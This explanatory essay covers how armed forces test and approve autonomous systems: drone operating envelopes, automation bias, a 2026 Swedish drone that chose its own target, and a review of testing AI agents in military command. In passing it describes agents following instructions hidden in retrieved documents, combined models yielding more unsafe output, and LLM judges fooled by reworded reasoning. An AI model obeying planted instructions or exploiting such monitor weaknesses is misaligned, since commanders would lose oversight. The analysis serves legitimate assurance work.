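Armed forces can approve a machine for one task in stated conditions rather than for general use. Makers of driverless cars already specify the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for, which they call its operational design domain. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, suggest adapting this method for military software. They point out that a battlefield is much harder to describe in advance than a road network, and that carmakers do not face an enemy who can change the conditions.

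Warships with Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships against aircraft and missiles, use a related method. Before each deployment, officers and senior sailors review the mission and prepare several packages of automatic and semi-automatic behaviour. The captain can then activate the package that suits the situation. This takes a lot of human work, as Feldman and colleagues note, but it lets the people who will use the system adjust how independently it acts to suit a particular sea, season and enemy. It also gives them a reason to learn what each setting does. The Patriot crews of 2003, by contrast, knew little about the data tables that shaped their system's behaviour.

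The patrol drone could go through similar stages. The army might first approve it to photograph one valley by day and fly home if it lost contact. After more tests, the army might allow it to work at night, and later to follow vehicles. Each approval would need evidence about the new task, but testers could reuse what they had already learned about take-off, landing and navigation.

Service experience can support a wider envelope, but only for tasks the drone has already performed. After 3,000 patrols without straying outside its area, its users could be 95 per cent confident that it strays on fewer than one patrol in 1,000 under similar conditions. Those patrols would provide almost no evidence of how well it would follow a vehicle. To test that, engineers could have the new software record what it would have done during ordinary patrols while the approved software continued to fly the drone.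 They could then safely compare thousands of these choices with those of experienced operators.

However, the recordings would cover only the route the approved software flew. If the new software would have turned left to follow a truck where the approved software flew straight on, nobody can know what the new software would have detected or done after the turn. The army would still need real flights to test the new behaviour, starting in places where a mistake would do little harm.

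A system's good record in service can also make people too willing to allow it more independent action, through the same automation bias that affected the Patriot crews. Feldman and colleagues describe a system that ranks options for its user. If the top option is usually the best, the user soon starts to select it automatically.

If operators approve 995 of a drone's 1,000 proposals, the software may be very good, or the operators may have stopped checking. Supervisors could find out by adding 20 proposals they know are wrong. If operators reject 19 of the 20, their approval of the others is useful evidence that the software is good. If they reject only four, they have missed most of the errors, and their approvals give the army no basis for allowing the drone more freedom.

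Armed forces also need a way to narrow an envelope again, because enemies, software and surroundings change. Richard and colleagues propose that approvals expire under stated conditions and that a measured change in behaviour trigger a new review. They also point to plans used for medical devices, in which a regulator authorises a limited range of changes in advance. Under a similar plan, a drone's maker might be allowed to update the drone's maps at any time but need a new approval to change its target recognition.

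### A Swedish drone and a human-drawn map

In a Swedish test in January 2026, a drone acted independently within set limits. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported in September that the drone had chosen its own target but relied on a map drawn by people. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the article, gives more detail. The drone was an ALMA, made by BAE Systems, with software from Scaleout. Flying over a snowy test range, it detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive.

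People defined the mission, set its limits and pressed the button to start it. A pilot stood by throughout but did not need to intervene. The NATO backing in the headline probably refers to DIANA, the alliance's programme for new technology companies. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports that DIANA selected Scaleout in 2025.

In this arrangement, people decide where an attack is acceptable, and the software makes the harder decision of which vehicle to attack. If people are certain that an area contains only enemy vehicles, a wrong choice wastes a bomb but does not kill a bystander. The map also makes testing easier, because the drone only has to tell apart the kinds of object that could be in that area.

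But the map depends on information that goes out of date. An ambulance 5 kilometres away, driving at 60 kilometres an hour, can reach the area in five minutes. If the people who drew the map had checked only that far out, they could rely on it for no more than five minutes. A time limit on the attack is therefore as important as the boundary. The drone must also locate itself accurately, or it may attack the right kind of vehicle outside the boundary.

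The test shows that a small drone can find, rank and strike a target without a person choosing it. The report describes only one strike, which is too few to tell how often the drone would choose badly, and BAE's announcement of the event did not mention that strike. A drone that makes its decisions on board should be harder to stop by jamming, but the test did not demonstrate this because the link to the pilot worked throughout.

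Scaleout has also described tests at Karlskoga, in Sweden, at −18 °C, in which all the software ran on the drone. The drone in that account is a different one, so the flight may be too. The cold and snow made those tests more realistic than a laboratory trial, but the snow may also have made the task easier, because a dark vehicle is easier to detect on a white field than under trees.

### AI agents in military command

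Armed forces are also deciding how much freedom to give software that helps commanders plan. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal through a series of steps. It can search databases, use other software, store what it has learned and delegate work to other agents. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

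Such agents do not fly or shoot, but commanders may send people and weapons where the agents suggest. Richard and colleagues asked in August 2026 whether existing test methods could support promises like the Pentagon's. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO publications, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They found that the practices rest on eight assumptions, all of which AI agents weaken:

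| What testers assume | How an AI agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and test examples of each | The agent combines actions in ways that nobody listed |
| They know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses its own sources, and may follow instructions hidden in a document it retrieves |
| The system's connections stay fixed | The agent can gain new tools, databases and helper agents after certification |
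| Repeated trials sample the same stable process | Each step affects the next, so small differences can grow |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory can change its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents send one another free-form messages that no specification covers |
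| A person can supervise the system | Agents can produce proposals faster than anyone can check them |

One of the review's invented scenarios shows how sorting behaviour into classes can fail. An agent proposes transferring two military units. One is a maintenance unit, which would move between support areas. The other is protecting the main attack and would move an hour before the attack begins. Because both are transfers, a tester might put them in the same class and check only the harmless one.

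Agents are also harder to test when their tasks involve many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, will complete a 50-step task correctly only about 61 per cent of the time. Testing steps individually would make it look much more reliable. The final answer may also look plausible even if an earlier step was wrong, such as a query to the wrong database.

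An agent's memory creates a problem even if nobody changes its software. In another scenario, an agent maintains a picture of the ships in an area and passes it from one watch to the next. It stores its own guesses alongside observations, and the officer who takes over cannot tell them apart. After a few weeks, the agent may behave differently from the one testers examined, although its version number is the same.

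Groups of agents can also fail even when each agent works properly. One agent may produce a sound supply plan and another a sound plan of attack, but the two plans may assume different dates. The review cites a security experiment in which attackers got unsafe output from either of two AI models alone less than 3 per cent of the time, but from the two combined 43 per cent of the time. The experiment did not involve military planning, but it is a clear reason not to assume that a group is safe because its members passed separate safety tests.

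Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how autonomous military systems will behave. The weak point is the inference from test results to real use. An agent may have passed every required test, but if it has since acquired new tools and memories, those results are for a different system. Richard and colleagues inferred agents' weaknesses from how they work and did not test any, so their review does not prove that agents will fail in service. Secret programmes may also have solutions that outsiders cannot see.

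Narrower claims are easier to support because testers can check what each one depends on. The claim "This agent gives commanders sound advice" requires all eight assumptions to hold in every situation. A narrower claim is that, for the next 30 days, the agent will only recommend fuel deliveries among twelve named depots, and a separate program will block any delivery that leaves a depot below its reserve. Testers can list the depots, try unusual levels of demand and check the blocking program on its own.

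The review sets out ten such narrower claims. Some concern the agent's role and whether testers can spot an unsafe plan behind a reasonable-looking answer. Others concern whether people can detect changes in behaviour, trace their causes and correct them in time. The rest concern groups of agents, including whether investigators can follow an error from one agent to another. Even these claims depend on immature methods, many of which nobody has tried in military command.

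One of the more promising methods, which closely resembles runtime assurance, checks each action just before the agent carries it out and blocks any that break a written rule. This works for a rule such as "do not reassign a unit within two hours of an attack it is protecting", because a program can look up the unit and the time. But a commander might say "support the main attack", which a program can't check this way, so people have to turn such intentions into precise rules and may leave something out.

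Testers can also ask another language model to judge the agent's steps, which is much quicker than having people read them. But the review reports that rewording the judge's instructions can change its verdict even when the meaning stays the same. In one study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judge's false positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Such judges are useful for finding cases a person should examine, but they are a poor basis for certification.

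To detect gradual change, testers first need to know how much the agent's behaviour normally varies, which they can measure by running the same task many times with the same starting memory. If the agent recommends a certain depot in 70 to 80 of every 100 runs, and a month later in only 40, its behaviour has changed. Testers can also keep an untouched copy of the certified agent, give it a sample of the working agent's inputs and compare the answers. A person still has to find the cause of any difference, which may be a fault or something useful the working agent has learned.

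The largest gap is human supervision, which Richard and colleagues did not assess in detail because it requires experiments with people as well as software. They argue that until such experiments provide evidence, promises of human oversight are based only on an operator being present. If an officer needs two minutes to check a proposal and the agents produce 120 an hour, the officer can properly check only 30 and has to approve the other 90 unread or let them wait. A monitor could easily enforce a limit of 30 proposals an hour, but armed forces would lose much of the speed that makes agents attractive to them.
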